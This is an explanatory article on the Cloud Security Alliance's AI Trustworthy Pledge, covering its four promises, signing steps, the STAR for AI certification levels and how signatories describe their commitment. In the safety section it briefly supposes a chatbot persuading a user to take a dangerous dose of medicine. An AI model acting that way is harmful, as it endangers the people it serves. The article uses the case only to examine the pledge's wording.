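# The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Trustworthy Pledge and Its Signatories

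## What the pledge says and how an organization signs it

The AI Trustworthy Pledge is a voluntary public commitment about how an organization builds, runs and uses artificial intelligence. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, opened it for signature on 11 June 2025. Signatories promise to ensure their AI systems are safe and lawful, to be transparent about them, to act ethically and answer for the results, and to protect personal data. In return, CSA gives them a digital badge and shows their logo on its website.

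According to its *History*, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) began with a talk that Jim Reavis, now its chief executive, gave to security managers in Las Vegas in November 2008. Cloud computing was new then, and buyers had started to worry about its security. CSA's members now include cloud providers, AI companies and the businesses that buy from them, and it relies on volunteers from that community for much of its research.

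The Cloud Security Alliance's (CSA's) main tool for showing buyers whom to trust is its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. CSA usually dates STAR to 2011, though its own history puts the launch of the registry in 2012. A provider fills in a questionnaire, the CAIQ, on how its service implements each security control on a list. It can also bring in an outside auditor. Either way, CSA publishes the result in the STAR Registry, where customers can look it up.

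### From "AI Safety Pledge" to AI Trustworthy Pledge

The pledge came out of CSA's plan to extend STAR to AI. On 20 January 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced a partnership with Whistic, a company whose software checks the security of suppliers, and named an AI extension of STAR as one focus of the work. Nine days later CSA's chief technology officer described that extension in more detail in *Can GenAI Services Be Trusted?* (Catteddu, 2025), without mentioning a pledge. He proposed a catalogue of controls for AI services, the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), and a scheme for auditing services against it. The draft catalogue already had 242 control objectives.

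By May, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Program for AI* listed an "AI Safety Pledge" alongside the controls, the auditing scheme and a future certificate. CSA described the pledge as a set of high-level principles that companies could promise to support, drawn from the AICM and meant as a stepping stone to certification. On 9 June CSA released a short introductory document under the new name, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Trustworthy Pledge Overview* (2025), and launched the pledge two days later. CSA did not explain the name change in its launch announcement. In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* still listed an "AI safety pledge" among the parts of the program, a few paragraphs above a description of the AI Trustworthy Pledge.

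The new name is closer to the vocabulary Catteddu had used in January. He defined a trustworthy service as one that is robust, reliable, resilient, explainable, controllable, transparent and accountable, and that also protects privacy, promotes fairness and obeys the law. The pledge includes much of that list but omits robustness, reliability, resilience and controllability, which is a pity because engineers have at least partial tests for them. CSA had planned to draw the pledge from the AICM, but none of the wordings it has published ties a principle to a particular control.

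In its launch release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) presented voluntary commitments as a way to get the industry to agree on responsible practice before formal certification arrived. By that account, the pledge is deliberately general, and STAR for AI was to provide the detail later.

### How an organization signs

*The AI Trust Imperative* (Catteddu, 2025), published the day after the launch, describes how an organization signs the pledge. Someone at the organization goes to the STAR for AI web page, ticks a box to express interest and leaves contact details. An automated email then leads them to a short form, where the organization formally takes the pledge, agrees to let CSA represent it as a signatory, and provides its logo and web address. CSA sends the organization a badge for use on websites and social media and adds its logo to the pledge's page.

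Four months later, the Cloud Security Alliance's *How Organizations Can Lead the Way in Trustworthy AI* (2025) described the same process in four steps and added to Catteddu's account that the applicant confirms "alignment with the four principles". It also stated that signing is free and requires neither CSA membership nor an entry in the STAR Registry. In November 2026, CSA's page *Organizations Committed to the AI Trustworthy Pledge* still invited new signatories to submit an email address to get the badge and the listing.

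CSA uses two kinds of language for signing the pledge. Confirming "alignment" with a principle means roughly that the company already follows it, while the text that signatories have reproduced says "I will", which is a promise about the future. A company with no privacy program could honestly make the promise but not confirm the alignment. A customer who sees the badge therefore cannot tell whether the company meant to describe its current practice or its intentions.

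CSA also describes no step between the form and the badge at which somebody checks the answer. According to the subtitle of the launch release, the pledge identifies organizations "truly committed to responsible, trustworthy AI", but the published procedure includes no way to turn other organizations away, so one that intends to change nothing can complete every step.

The security-testing firm Cobalt announced that it had "achieved" the pledge by completing the CAIQ, the STAR questionnaire for cloud services, in a release that CIO Influence ran as *Cobalt Achieves CSA AI Trustworthy Pledge*. CSA's published steps do not call for any questionnaire. Cobalt most likely signed the pledge and completed the questionnaire separately, then announced them as one.

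### The four promises

CSA sends the pledge to organizations that ask for it and summarizes it on its public pages. The fullest public wording comes from a signatory, the cybersecurity company Andesite, which reproduced four promises phrased as "I will" and "I commit." That phrasing reads like text from a form, and Andesite had no obvious reason to invent it, so this is probably what signatories agree to. CSA's summaries differ from this wording, and from one another, in ways that change what a signatory commits to.

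| Principle | Text reproduced by Andesite | Cloud Security Alliance, launch release, June 2025 | Cloud Security Alliance, article, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and law | Systems that are lawful and "safe for users" | "Prioritizing user safety" and legal compliance | Developing and managing systems "safely" and lawfully |
| Transparency | "Foster transparency" about one's systems | "Being transparent" about one's systems | Systems "explainable and open in how they function" |
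| Ethics | Ethical conduct, fairness, explainability; "take responsibility for the outcomes" | Ethical conduct, fairness, ability to explain outcomes | Fair development, with responsibility "clearly assigned" |
| Privacy | "Highest standards of privacy" | "Highest standards of privacy protection" | "Highest standards of data privacy" |

Signatories promise safe and compliant systems. Compliance has a clear test. For example, if a court finds that a signatory's hiring software broke discrimination law, the signatory has also broken the pledge. But it already had to obey that law, so promising compliance adds a public statement and no new duty.

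The safety half could add a good deal, depending on the version. Read literally, a promise that systems "are safe for users" is about the result, so a chatbot that persuades a user to take a dangerous dose of medicine breaks it, however careful the developer was. The launch release's phrase, "prioritizing user safety", is about the developer's priorities. Under that wording, the same company could cite its safety reviews as evidence that it had put safety first, despite the harm. To show a breach, a critic would need evidence that the company knew of the danger and released the product anyway. CSA's October wording is about whether the organization develops and manages its systems safely. None of the versions specifies what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. No system is safe in every use, so signatories presumably accept some level of risk, which each has to choose for itself.

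The safety half of the promise covers users. When a bank scores loan applicants with AI, the user is the bank's loan officer, not the applicant. An applicant whom the system wrongly rejects has to rely on the legal half of the promise or on the promise about ethics.

**Transparency.** Signatories promise to foster transparency about the AI systems they design, run or adopt. A company breaks this promise if it passes off a chatbot as a human employee or publishes a false account of the data behind its model. Breaches other than outright deception are hard to identify because the pledge doesn't specify who should receive the information or what it should cover. One developer could publish error rates, training data and a record of failures, while another could publish only a paragraph saying that its product "uses AI", and both would have fostered transparency to some degree.

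CSA's October version is far stricter because it asks that the AI system itself be open and that how it functions be explainable. Catteddu's commentary on the principle similarly calls black-box AI incompatible with accountability and argues that people deserve to understand how a system reached a decision that affects their lives. Many companies that sell AI products build them on large language models from other developers. They often know little about the training data, and even the developers cannot fully explain why such a model gave a particular answer. These companies would struggle to comply with the October wording, whereas the text that Andesite reproduced only requires them to be open about what they know.

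Under **ethical accountability**, signatories promise to "take responsibility for the outcomes", the most demanding words in the pledge. A software company would clearly break this promise if it blamed "the algorithm" when its product wrongly cut off someone's benefits. But the pledge does not specify whether responsibility means an apology, a repair or compensation. Many software contracts disclaim liability for the product's output, and a vendor with such a clause might say that it accepts moral responsibility but decline to pay.

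The launch release omits the responsibility clause, so anyone who knows the pledge only through that release will have missed the promise that would be hardest for a signatory to keep. Catteddu's list of commitments, which is worded almost identically to the release, omits it too. In October CSA brought responsibility back as something an organization must assign clearly. That is a weaker duty, because a vendor can clearly assign responsibility to its customer in a contract. There is some evidence beyond Andesite that signatories saw the stronger version when they signed. Cloud Carib, a Caribbean cloud provider, declares in its paraphrase of the four principles, *Trust in AI Isn't Optional. It's Foundational*, that it takes responsibility for the impact of its AI. It is unlikely to have got that commitment from the launch release.

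No version of the pledge includes a test for "fairness", and writing one is difficult because definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose a lender's model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of one group would repay and 50% of another, the model approves 76% of the first group and 55% of the second, so the groups have equal error rates but different approval rates. As long as the two groups repay at different rates, no model that does better than chance can equalize both. A signatory therefore has to choose a definition of fairness, and the pledge lets it choose whichever one its product already meets. "Explainability" is also loosely defined. Catteddu reads it as being able to explain what a system decided and why the decision fits ethical principles and "organizational values", and each signatory chooses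 its own values.

The promises on safety and transparency both list six activities: designing, developing, deploying, operating, managing and adopting AI. The ethics promise lists only the first five and uses the phrase "my AI systems". The launch release and Catteddu's list also leave out adoption there, so the omission cannot be a copying error by Andesite. CSA has not explained the omission.

The gap is smaller than it looks for most organizations that only use other companies' AI. A shop that puts a supplier's chatbot on its website is deploying and operating that chatbot, so it can hardly claim that the promise doesn't apply. The case is harder for an organization whose staff use an outside service unmodified, as when a recruitment team asks a commercial chatbot to rank applications. The organization has adopted an AI system, but it is debatable whether it "operates" or "manages" one,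 and the system is not obviously "my" system. Read strictly, the pledge still commits the organization to safety, legal compliance, transparency and privacy, but not to fairness, explanation or responsibility for outcomes, which a rejected applicant might reasonably think were the promises that mattered. A generous reading closes the gap by counting the management of bought-in tools as "management", and CSA could remove the doubt by adding a word to the pledge.

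**Privacy practices.** The last promise is to protect personal data "with the highest standards of privacy". A company would break it by selling customers' records without their consent, or by training a model on data it had said it would not use. This is the only promise whose wording barely changes between versions. CSA doesn't specify which standards count as the highest, and the strictest option would often be not to collect the data at all, which few signatories can have intended. In practice, signatories cite protections they already have. The payments company IXOPAY, in a report by The Paypers, cited its certification under the card industry's security rules and its compliance with European data protection law. Cloud Carib cited keeping data within its region. These measures protect against different dangers, and the pledge includes no way to judge which standard is higher or whether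 either is high enough.

IXOPAY also listed "auditability" among its ethical commitments, though the word appears neither in the text Andesite reproduced nor in CSA's summaries. The pledge's loose wording also allows a signatory to read more into it than CSA put there, and to hold itself to that reading.

### What CSA does not ask for

An applicant submits contact details, a confirmation, a logo, a web address and permission to use them. CSA's published pages list no required evidence, such as a policy document, a test result or the name of the person in charge of AI. They give no minimum seniority for the person who fills in the form, although that person commits the whole organization. They also set no metrics, such as limits on error rates or incidents, that a signatory could later fail to meet.

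The published pages also mention no deadline for a signatory to bring its systems into line with the pledge, and no progress reports, audit or renewal. A company that signed in June 2025 could therefore still be showing the badge years later, after changing its products or owners, without having been asked to review the four promises. Even at STAR's lowest level, a provider answers a questionnaire about a particular service, and CSA publishes the answers for outsiders to read and dispute. The pledge covers everything an organization does with AI, but signing it produces no comparable record.

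CSA may set further terms on the form, which it shows only to applicants. The overview document is less likely to contain them, since CSA describes it as covering the pledge's purpose and benefits, the steps to sign, and the connection with STAR for AI. The public pages describe no procedure for complaints or for removing an organization from the list. A customer who believes a signatory has broken the pledge can write to CSA's general inquiries address, but has no published rule to cite and no way of knowing whether CSA would investigate.

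## How the pledge relates to STAR for AI certification

CSA uses STAR for AI to collect the kind of evidence that the pledge doesn't require. An AI service provider can publish a self-assessment, have a language model score it, or bring in an outside auditor. CSA's published requirements for these steps don't include signing the pledge, although for more than a year CSA presented the pledge as the place to start.

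### The AI Controls Matrix

STAR for AI is based on the AICM, which CSA published in July 2025. Its entries, called control objectives, are short statements of what an organization should do, such as keeping a record of where its training data came from. The first version had 243 control objectives in 18 domains (Catteddu, 2025, *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*). Version 1.1, which CSA released in June 2026, has 247, still in 18 domains, and comes with a 320-question questionnaire, according to CSA analyst Bregkou (2026) in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*.

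Most of the matrix is ordinary computer security. CSA kept all of its older Cloud Controls Matrix and added a Model Security domain, whose 13 controls deal with dangers such as poisoned training data and stolen models. In *Enhancing Trust in AI*, Taylor (2025) of the audit firm Coalfire counted 37 controls specific to AI, 183 that apply to both AI and cloud services, and 22 for cloud services alone. These add up to 242, the size of the draft, so the breakdown probably predates the final version. A provider has to consider background checks on staff and locks on data centers as well as its model. The pledge has little to do with any of this, and Catteddu's summary of its four promises doesn't mention security.

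The matrix also covers some of what the pledge omits or leaves vague. It has controls on human oversight and resistance to attack, and on fairness it requires regular evaluation for bias. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) suggest that auditors check whether the provider uses measures such as "demographic parity" (equal approval rates between groups) or "equalized odds" (equal error rates). The provider still chooses the measure, but an auditor can ask which one and what the results were.

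The matrix also defines responsibility more specifically than the pledge, which has the same four promises for every role. It assigns each control to one or more of five roles: the cloud provider, the model developer, the platform that connects models to business systems, the maker of the finished application, and the customer. A company that builds a product on another company's model can therefore state which controls are its own and which belong to its supplier.

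### Level 1: a questionnaire, with or without a score

A provider reaches Level 1 without an outside auditor, by completing the AI-CAIQ and submitting it to the STAR Registry, where anyone can read the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) opened this level on 23 October 2025.

The AI-CAIQ extends the CAIQ, the questionnaire for cloud services. Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Attestation* describes the CAIQ as more than 250 questions a customer might ask a cloud provider. A company can answer all of them without explaining how it trained a model or how it protects one from manipulation. The CAIQ that Cobalt completed, for example, would not earn the company a Level 1 listing for AI.

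For each control, the AI-CAIQ contains the text of the control, one or more questions about it, and space to justify the answer and give evidence. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a provider may answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documents the gaps, a plan to fix them and a target date. A buyer who counts the "yes" answers without reading the justifications may therefore overestimate how fully the provider meets the controls.

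A provider can then submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, a scoring tool that the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) opened to AI questionnaires on 20 November 2025. A language model grades the answers for completeness, clarity and "governance maturity", and a passing score earns a badge in the Registry. This should catch blank, evasive or muddled answers, which are common enough in supplier questionnaires to make the check worthwhile. But the tool grades the text of the self-assessment, so a clear, detailed but false answer could pass.

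When CSA launched the tool for cloud questionnaires in June 2025, it also let providers revise and resubmit their answers, with no limit for CSA members and up to ten times for others. Each attempt produced a private report with a grade for every question. If the same terms apply to AI questionnaires, a provider with a low grade on data protection can get the same badge by rewriting its answer without improving its data protection. In *Valid-AI-ted*, CSA predicted that buyers would soon filter the Registry by score. That would be more useful to them than a badge, but CSA would have to publish some of the information it had been sending only to the provider.

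### Level 2: an outside auditor

Level 2 also opened on 20 November 2025, with Microsoft and Zendesk as the first two organizations to achieve it. At the time, it required a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and an AI-CAIQ that had passed Valid-AI-ted. Anthropic, Zendesk and the AI company Sierra had already posted their certificates in the Registry by October.

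An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether an organization has policies for AI, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own performance, but does not work through the AICM. By Bregkou's comparison with AICM version 1.1, the ISO standard fully covers 145 of the 247 controls, partly covers 97 and does not cover five. Under the original rules, a human auditor had examined the management system, but for a good part of the AICM the only required check was a language model's reading of the provider's answers. Vinay Patel, Zendesk's chief trust and security officer, said that Level 2 gave customers "clear, independently validated assurance". That was accurate for the certificate but overstated how thoroughly the questionnaire had been checked. CSA called this process an initial version and said it planned to strengthen it.

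It has since done so, and has added routes. By November 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* offered four ways to reach Level 2, each apparently open only to providers with a Valid-AI-ted AI-CAIQ in the Registry:

- **ISO/IEC 27001.** A provider with a certificate under this general standard for information security extends it to AI through the AICM. It does not need ISO/IEC 42001.
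- **ISO/IEC 42001.** The provider extends its AI management certificate with the AICM's more detailed controls.
- **A broader package for highly regulated industries.** This presumably combines the two certificates, since CSA accepts either or both.
- **SOC 2.** An accountant reports on the provider's controls, using criteria from the AICM in addition to the usual ones. CSA published guidance for accountants on these engagements in March 2026.

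The Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) now requires the auditor to make the submission for the ISO routes, whereas in 2025 organizations submitted their own documents. CSA also now describes the AICM controls on the ISO/IEC 42001 route as "implemented and assessed", which suggests that auditors examine them directly.

Older descriptions of Level 2 are therefore out of date. In August 2026, *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* (Colby, 2026), on the audit firm Linford & Co's website, said that Level 2 was available only to holders of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CSA's own page gave the same rule that month. Buyers now need to check the route and date behind a Level 2 badge, because one provider may have had its AI management audited and another only its information security, with the AICM added.

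| Step | What the organization provides | Who checks it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Contact details, a confirmation and a logo | Nobody, under the published procedure | Logo and badge |
| Level 1 | Completed AI-CAIQ | No outside party | The answers, in the STAR Registry |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted | The same questionnaire | A language model | The answers and a badge |
| Level 2, ISO routes | One or both ISO certificates, extended with the AICM, and a Valid-AI-ted AI-CAIQ | A certification auditor, who also makes the submission | Registry listing and Level 2 badge |
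| Level 2, SOC 2 route | A SOC 2 report with AICM criteria and a Valid-AI-ted AI-CAIQ | An accountant | Registry listing and Level 2 badge |

### Following the transparency promise through the program

Suppose a company trains a model to rank job applications, and a hospital is thinking of buying it. The hospital wants to know what data the company used, because a model trained on past hiring decisions may repeat any bias in those decisions.

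If the company has only signed the pledge, the hospital knows that the company promised to "foster transparency" about its AI systems. The hospital learns nothing about the data from that promise, but can quote it when asking the company.

The AICM control whose name most closely matches the promise is DSP-20, "Data Provenance and Transparency", which requires a provider to document and trace its data sources and to make them available as the law requires. The AI-CAIQ turns such requirements into questions. CSA's published example, from a control on audit policies, is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A similar question for DSP-20 would be whether the company documents and traces its data sources.

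At Level 1, the hospital can read the company's answer. A good answer might explain that the training data was 200,000 applications to 30 former clients, with names removed. A poor one might be "Yes, we follow a documented data governance process." Even that is a specific public statement, and the hospital can ask to see the documents. If the company also has the Valid-AI-ted badge, its answers were good enough overall to pass, though it could presumably have passed with one weak answer among some 300 others.

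At Level 2, an auditor can examine the company's records. CSA's guidelines for auditing model developers list 14 checks for DSP-20. Among other things, the auditor should verify that the company has identified the origin, type and format of all its training data, recorded every change it made to the data, and tracked which version of the data went into which model. If the 200,000 applications were really scraped from a jobs website, the audit is the step most likely to reveal it. CSA acknowledges in the guidelines that how closely an auditor follows the list is partly a matter of judgment.

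Even then, the hospital might not find out what the data was. DSP-20 requires disclosure only "according to legal and regulatory requirements", so where no law gives customers a right to the information, a company can keep perfect records and show them only to the auditor. The control therefore requires less disclosure than most people would expect from a promise of transparency.

Two other controls would help the hospital more. MDS-03 covers model documentation. Auditors check that the documentation includes intended uses, limitations and performance, and that the developer has a way to get it to the people who need it. GRC-14 requires a provider to evaluate how explainable its service is and to communicate the result, "including possible limitations and exceptions". This requirement is more realistic than CSA's October 2025 wording of the pledge, because a company that cannot fully explain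 its model's decisions can still meet it by evaluating the problem properly and telling its customers.

### Whether an organization has to sign first

The pledge does not relate to STAR for AI certification. The two are easy to confuse because CSA long described the pledge as the first step in a sequence. In July 2025, Catteddu set out a "Progressive Journey" that began with the pledge, continued with the AICM and ended with certification. Taylor went further the following month and wrote that an organization should adopt the pledge "to qualify for Level 1". Level 1 did not launch until two months later, so Taylor was at best describing a plan.

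When Level 1 opened, CSA announced that organizations could earn it by completing and publishing the AI-CAIQ. The announcement did not mention the pledge. CSA's current instructions for getting listed do not include signing the pledge either. Their four steps are to prepare, complete the assessment, submit it, and get listed.

CSA calls the pledge a "precursor to STAR for AI Level 1," which is best read as advice to sign the pledge first. That is reasonable for a company that has never discussed its AI policy, since a short list of principles is easier to bring to a board than Level 1's 320 questions. A company that is ready to answer those questions gains nothing toward certification by signing the pledge first.

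The advice also doesn't suit every signatory. STAR for AI is for organizations that build, deploy or embed AI in services they offer to others. The pledge is also open to organizations that only adopt AI, such as a law firm whose staff use a commercial chatbot. The firm can use the AICM's controls for customers to improve its own practice, but it has no AI service to list in the Registry, so the pledge is not a precursor to a listing.

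The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has gradually moved the pledge out of the main steps to certification. In February 2026, and still in August, its STAR for AI page listed the pledge among the program's "Key Components", next to the AICM and Level 2, with an invitation to sign. Bregkou's July account of the path to certification, however, began with downloading the AICM and left out the pledge. By November, CSA had rewritten the page around the levels and routes and listed the pledge as a linked resource at the bottom, with a note that signing takes place elsewhere.

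CSA does not explain the move on the new page. The most likely reason is that the pledge had served its purpose at launch, which was to give companies something to commit to before certification existed. Once providers could publish an assessment or hire an auditor, CSA had less need to lead the program with a pledge.

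## Who signed and how they describe it

At least 17 organizations had signed the pledge by November 2026. CSA named nine of them at the launch, and the other eight announced it themselves. The real total is probably higher, because signatories don't have to announce that they signed.

### The launch signatories

In its launch release, the Cloud Security Alliance named nine organizations and mentioned unnamed "other AI-forward organizations". The nine were:

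- Airia, which sells a platform for building and managing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision)
- Endor Labs, which looks for vulnerabilities in the code that companies write or borrow
- Deloitte Consulting Srl S.B., a consultancy
- Okta, which manages logins and access rights
- Reco, which monitors how a company's staff use online applications, including AI tools
- Redblock, which uses AI agents to automate the management of user accounts
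- Securiti AI, which finds and protects sensitive data
- Whistic, which checks suppliers' security
- Zscaler, which filters traffic between a company's staff, its applications and the internet

Seven of the nine sell products for security, privacy or supplier risk, as one would expect of a pledge run by a cloud security body. They also have a commercial reason to sign, since customers who worry about AI are the most likely to buy from them. At least two have closer ties to CSA. Whistic was already its partner in extending STAR to AI, and Zscaler joined its AI foundation in August 2026, according to CSA's announcement, *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026). The launch list may therefore reflect CSA's existing network more than the pledge's appeal to the wider industry.

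Deloitte is a network of legally separate firms, and at the launch the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) named only one of them, an Italian company. The "Srl" in its name marks a limited company, and "S.B." a *società benefit*, a business whose statutes commit it to some public good as well as to profit. When CSA listed the early adopters again in October 2025, it shortened the name to "Deloitte". A bank that hires Deloitte in Chicago to review its lending model could reasonably take that to mean that its own consultants had signed, but the Italian company's signature doesn't show whether they did.

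### Later signatories

The eight later signatories are a more varied group. The payments company IXOPAY (2025) announced its signature in September, and Cyata (2025), which controls what AI agents can access inside a company, followed in October, on the day it announced its CSA membership. SysAid makes software for IT help desks. Its announcement, Alexander Raif's *SysAid has signed the Cloud security Alliance’s AI Trustworthy Pledge*, appears below a badge dated 2025. Cobalt, whose experts attack customers' systems to find weaknesses, announced its signature in January 2026. The others are Andesite, Cloud Carib, Kontent.ai, which makes software for managing website content, and Rocky.ai, which sells an AI coach for employees.

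Counting Andesite, Cyata and Cobalt, ten of the 17 sell security, privacy or supplier-risk products. All 17 sell technology or advice to other businesses. The pledge is also open to organizations that only use AI, but none of the 17 is a hospital, bank or government agency. Publicity could explain this, since a software company can use a press release about signing to impress customers, and a hospital would have little reason to issue one.

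None of the 17 signatories develops leading general-purpose AI models, but the 17 are only part of the list, so OpenAI, Google or Anthropic may have signed. Anthropic has posted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the STAR Registry and Microsoft has reached STAR for AI Level 2. Neither step requires signing the pledge, so neither shows whether the company has signed. When the Cloud Security Alliance announced Microsoft's certification, Oliver Bell of Microsoft talked about turning responsible-AI principles into "verifiable" assurance and didn't mention the pledge.

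### The public list

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) displays signatories' logos on its list, but the text contains no names, signing dates or total. CSA writes only that each organization has "affirmed their alignment" with the principles. A buyer who searches the text for a supplier's name will find nothing, even if the supplier has signed. Many of the logos are recognizable, but a logo doesn't identify the legal entity that signed, which matters for a group like Deloitte. Without dates, a visitor also can't tell whether a company signed in June 2025 or last week, or whether another has dropped off the list.

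CSA's articles don't establish how many companies have signed. In October 2025, a month after IXOPAY announced its signature with a supporting quote from CSA's chief executive, CSA named the same nine early adopters as it had in June. In February 2026 it invited companies to join a "growing list" but did not say how many were on it.

CSA could easily fix this, because it already keeps better records for its STAR Registry. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk*, for example, shows that the company joined on 25 March 2014 and gives a date for each questionnaire. A table of signatories' legal names and signing dates would be much simpler to maintain.

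### What signatories offer as evidence

Signatories mostly back up the pledge by citing things they already do. Andesite, for example, encrypts customers' data and does not train its AI on it. The statement about training is among the most useful any signatory has made, because it is specific and a customer can write it into a contract. But Andesite presents both practices as reasons signing made sense, so it presumably followed them before it signed.

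SysAid gives the most detail. Raif writes that the pledge "isn't about ticking a compliance box" and lists several safeguards. The software logs every action its AI takes and limits access by role, and each new agent is tested and approved before anyone uses it. A customer could check most of this in a product demonstration.

Raif's description is weakest on fairness. Under "Fair and explainable outcomes", it lists the approval step, anonymized data and built-in explanations, none of which measures whether the system treats people equally. If the software ranked requests from a foreign office as less urgent because the staff there wrote imperfect English, the problem would remain even if every log were complete and every agent approved.

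IXOPAY has a similar gap. It uses AI to prevent fraud and route payments on a platform that handles more than $40 billion a year. The system could block an honest customer's payment. IXOPAY applies its promise of fairness to transaction approvals and fraud detection, where this risk arises, but gives no error rate. Its concrete evidence includes a card-industry certificate and tokenization, which replaces card numbers with stand-in codes. Both protect card data from thieves but don't show how many good customers the fraud system turns away.

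Cyata calls the pledge's principles "architectural decisions" and describes a product that finds a company's AI agents, records who owns them and traces what they do. The product controls customers' AI, but the pledge covers the signatory's own AI, which Cyata gives no details about. Other security vendors could easily conflate the two as well, since their products closely resemble what they have promised.

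Cloud Carib cites two general security certificates, STAR Level 2 and ISO 27001. It is also developing AI for health care, finance and public services, where mistakes could be serious. It calls the pledge a "stepping stone" and says it is already preparing for STAR for AI Level 1. That is a good promise to make because customers can check in the Registry whether the company kept it.

Rocky.ai makes the boldest claim, telling business customers in *Understanding Rocky.ai's Commitment to Trustworthy AI* that its commitment "significantly reduces risk". Signing the pledge reduces risk only if the company also changes something, and Rocky.ai names no such change. The risk is real, since an employee might tell an AI coach about a conflict with a manager when the employer is paying for the service. Rocky.ai says employers receive anonymized, aggregate information, which is a relevant safeguard,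 but it doesn't connect this to the pledge.

None of these companies names a product that it changed, delayed or withdrew because of the pledge. Several wrote around the time they signed, before they had much chance to change anything, so their silence is only weak evidence that the pledge had no effect. A follow-up a year later would be more informative.

CSA has endorsed signatories in some of the announcements. In IXOPAY's release, Jim Reavis, CSA's chief executive, credited the company with "building systems that are transparent, secure, and accountable". He may have had good grounds for saying so, but they would not have come from the pledge's published procedure.

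### Zendesk, CSA's case study

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) used Zendesk, which makes customer service software, as its main example of the pledge at work. In an October 2025 article, CSA called the company a "compelling example" of how the pledge "translates into practice", but did not say that Zendesk had signed and left it out of the article's list of early adopters. Zendesk may well have signed, but most of the practices in the case study did not originate with the pledge.

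CSA first describes Zendesk's governance, which includes a management system for AI, an executive committee that oversees it, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Béatrice Moissinac (2025), in *Zendesk achieves ISO 42001 certification*, had described this work on the company's behalf in September without mentioning the pledge. An organization has to run its management system for a while before an auditor can certify it, so much of the work probably began before CSA launched the pledge in June. Moissinac also noted a limit that CSA omitted: the certificate did not yet cover two recent acquisitions, Local Measure and HyperArc.

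The case study then lists compliance with European, Californian and American health privacy law, and with HDS, a French certification for hosting health data. These requirements all predate the pledge, and Zendesk had to meet them anyway to serve customers in those markets.

Zendesk's software can remove personal details from text, its AI agents show their reasoning, and its generated replies include visible sources. These features fit the pledge's promises on privacy and transparency well, but CSA does not give dates for them or claim that Zendesk built them because of the pledge. Zendesk also had a commercial reason to build them, since a company whose chatbot has given a customer a wrong answer will want to know where the answer came from.

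CSA does not attribute any specific change at Zendesk to the pledge. To show an effect, it would have had to name something Zendesk did differently after signing, such as a feature it held back. The case study still usefully illustrates what a company could do to keep the four promises, and it is more concrete than the pledge itself.

Zendesk itself credits certification. In *Zendesk sets a new baseline for AI transparency*, published in November, Moissinac (2025) wrote that the company had "invested early in certifications" because customers and regulators wanted "detailed, verifiable evidence" of how it managed AI risks. She again did not mention the pledge, which would not have provided such evidence.

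### Cobalt and the cloud questionnaire

Cobalt's announcement of 22 January 2026 is the most confusing of the group. In the release, distributed by Business Wire, Cobalt said it had "achieved" the pledge "through completion of" version 4.0.3 of the CAIQ, CSA's cloud questionnaire. Cobalt also said the milestone confirmed its alignment with CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix. Nearly everything else in the release is about cloud security too, and AI comes up only in the name of the pledge and in Cobalt's description of its services as "human-led, AI-powered".

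Cobalt is described as having achieved an AI pledge by completing an assessment. That assessment was about cloud security, and Cobalt carried it out itself, so it is not evidence that anyone, including Cobalt, has assessed its AI. If a bank hired Cobalt to test its systems, the findings would amount to a list of ways to break into the bank. The bank would therefore want to know whether Cobalt feeds such findings to a language model, and whether another company runs that model and keeps copies. Cobalt's answers in the assessment could help, because they cover matters like encryption and access to data, but they need not mention a language model.

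If the officer wrongly believes that Cobalt got the pledge by completing a questionnaire, they might also assume that Andesite and Rocky.ai did the same, and take their badges to mean that each company has published hundreds of answers.

CSA's similar names are part of the trouble. The pledge is supposed to lead to "STAR for AI Level 1", while the cloud questionnaire leads to "STAR Level 1".

Cobalt's headline featured the pledge, although a completed CAIQ gives customers far more to examine than a signature does. In the same release, Andrew Obadiaru, Cobalt's head of security, said customers need proof that controls "hold up under attack" and contrasted active testing with "static documentation". His point is fair, but it counts against both questionnaires and pledges.

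The bank can avoid the confusion by checking the Registry, which lists the two questionnaires separately. Zendesk's listing has one entry for its cloud questionnaire, renewed in June 2026, and another for its AI questionnaire, from November 2025. The risk officer should look for an AI-CAIQ under Cobalt's name and, if there isn't one, ask Cobalt what it does with the findings.

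## What is known about whether such pledges work

CSA and the signatories wrote most of the published material on the pledge, and none of their articles or announcements measures whether signing changes how a company behaves. The evidence on that question comes from comparable schemes, some much older.

### CSA's case for the pledge

When the pledge launched, Catteddu argued that buyers increasingly weigh trustworthiness alongside performance, and that the pledge gives them a "clear signal" of which companies are serious. He expected each new signature to increase the peer pressure on others. He also repeated the launch release's argument that voluntary commitments would build consensus before certification.

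The argument about consensus is the easiest to compare with events. Certification did follow the pledge, with CSA opening the first level of STAR for AI four months later. But CSA had drafted the AICM before it mentioned a pledge, so the signatories can't have settled much of its content. The first two companies at Level 2, Microsoft and Zendesk, were also not among the nine launch signatories that CSA named. Cloud Carib, which signed and then began preparing for Level 1, is the best example so far of the path Catteddu had in mind.

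Peer pressure is plausible in an industry this small. A vendor that sees three competitors display the badge will wonder why it doesn't have one, but the easiest response is to fill in the form. Because competitors can see each other's badges but not each other's training data or error rates, the pressure is mostly to sign the pledge.

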